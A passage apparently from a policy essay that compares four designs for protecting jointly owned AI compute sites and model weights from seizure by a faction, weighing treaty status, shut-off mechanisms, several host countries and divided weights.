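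A contract or licence could provide some of this protection, but a host government can change the law that governs a contract, and its police can search a company's premises with a warrant.

### Four designs on the first day

The table compares the combinations by what a faction would have 24 hours after entering one site. This assumes that the shut-off works in time and that the site holds a usable copy of the weights until then.

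| Design | What the faction has | What the other founders have |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty status alone | Working chips and the model | A legal claim |
| Status with shut-off | Idle chips, and the model only if someone copied it before the shut-off | A legal claim, and no working cluster |
| Status with several hosts | Working chips at one site and the model | The same model and working chips elsewhere |
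| Status with shut-off and several hosts | Idle chips at one site, and the model only if someone copied it before the shut-off | The same model and working chips elsewhere |

If only its legal status protects the site, a faction whose soldiers are willing to enter gains nearly everything. A shut-off denies the faction most of that, but a faction that only wants to stop its opponents from using the machines could send in a few soldiers to prompt the owners to shut them off. Placing machines in several host countries solves this problem, because the opponents could keep using the models from abroad as long as they had a connection. Dividing the weights would improve any of the four designs. It would help most in the design with several hosts and no shut-off, where the faction would otherwise have unlimited time to copy the model.

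In the United States, the faction could replace the idle chips by commandeering private ones, so keeping the model weights from it would matter more than disabling the site. In a small host country, disabling the site would matter more, because the faction would have few other chips on which to run even a downloaded model. A small host would also find the full combination easier to accept, because it could not build such a site alone and membership would give it access to clusters abroad. The United States would be accepting limits on machines it could afford to build for itself.
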